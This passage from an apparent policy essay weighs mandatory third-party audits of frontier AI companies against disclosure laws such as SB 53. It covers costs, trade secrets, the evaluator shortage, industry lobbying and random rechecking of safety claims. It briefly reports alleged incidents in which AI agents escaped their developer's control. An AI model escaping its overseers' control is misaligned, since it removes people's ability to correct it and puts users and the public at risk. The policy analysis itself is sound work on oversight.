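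Cost is probably the weakest reason in the case of large companies. If an audit took four people a year, at $500,000 each including overheads, it would cost $2 million. That would be 0.4% of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million, but 4% for one with revenue of $50 million. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took only about half a person-year, though a full audit would cover far more. These figures support an exemption for small developers, and Desai also warns against audits so expensive that smaller firms can't take part.

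Trade secrets are a stronger argument against publishing everything than against an audit. A disclosure law has to let a company remove confidential material, but an auditor can read that material without showing it to a rival. A company may still worry that an auditor will leak its methods or go to work for a competitor. Confidentiality rules and cooling-off periods can reduce that risk, as they do in other kinds of auditing.

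The shortage of evaluators is harder to dismiss. If each of the six companies in the accord wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people by the end of December, and few people have the right skills. The methods are also immature. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports compulsory private verification but says the necessary tests "don't exist yet" and that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. It therefore argues for licensing private verifiers who would develop the science quickly. A sceptic could reply that the government shouldn't require a certificate before anyone knows what it should certify. A gradual start would help with both problems, since evaluators are unlikely to train in large numbers for work that companies can cancel at any time.

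Industry lobbying is part of the explanation, but companies do not all want the same thing. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, has since endorsed a plan that would require third-party safety reviews. Anthropic, which usually presents itself as the more cautious company, circulated a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

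A company can also support audits for self-interested reasons. A federal law may replace stricter state laws, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would partly have done, and a large company can afford audits that would burden a smaller rival. A company's endorsement is therefore weak evidence of how demanding a bill is, though these motives don't make the policy bad.

Lawmakers may also want evidence before they impose detailed rules. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a first step whose results can inform later laws, and reports that it inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. California's history fits this explanation, since Newsom's veto led to an expert report on frontier AI policy and then to a law that focuses on disclosure.

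### Whether disclosure should come first

AEI defends the current emphasis on disclosure, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A duty to publish a plan can apply to next year's models without a change in the law, while a compulsory test may be obsolete by then. Disclosure is also a first step toward audits, because an auditor needs a written commitment to compare with what the company did.

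Bad audits can also do harm. In the earlier numerical example, a board that trusted a biased report did worse than one with no test. An audit with a narrow scope and a reassuring conclusion could likewise leave customers or regulators worse off than no audit. This is a good reason to define independence and scope before making audits compulsory, which the accord has not done.

Others object that disclosure depends too much on the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 asking for binding safety standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents, and that outsiders could not tell whether the companies were keeping their own commitments. The groups called whistleblower protection important but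 left it out of their minimum demands. That seems a mistake, because auditors can depend heavily on what staff are willing to explain.

Events since SB 53 passed have strengthened the coalition's case. The law required companies to publish their plans, but only a lawsuit brought out how often OpenAI had allegedly lost control of its agents. Lawmakers who want to gather evidence first also have a reason to want some verification, because if they rely on companies' own reports, they may learn mostly what the companies want them to know.

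Lawmakers could require outside teams to recheck a random sample of a company's safety claims without requiring a full audit of every model. Suppose a company makes 20 important safety claims in a year, three of them are misleading, and an outside team rechecks four at random. The team has a 51% chance of picking at least one of the misleading claims. If the company misleads at the same rate the next year, the chance of picking at least one over the two years rises to 76%. The team would also need enough access and skill to recognise a misleading claim. But four rechecks need far fewer evaluators than 20, and a company that doesn't know which claims the team will choose has a reason to be careful with all of them.
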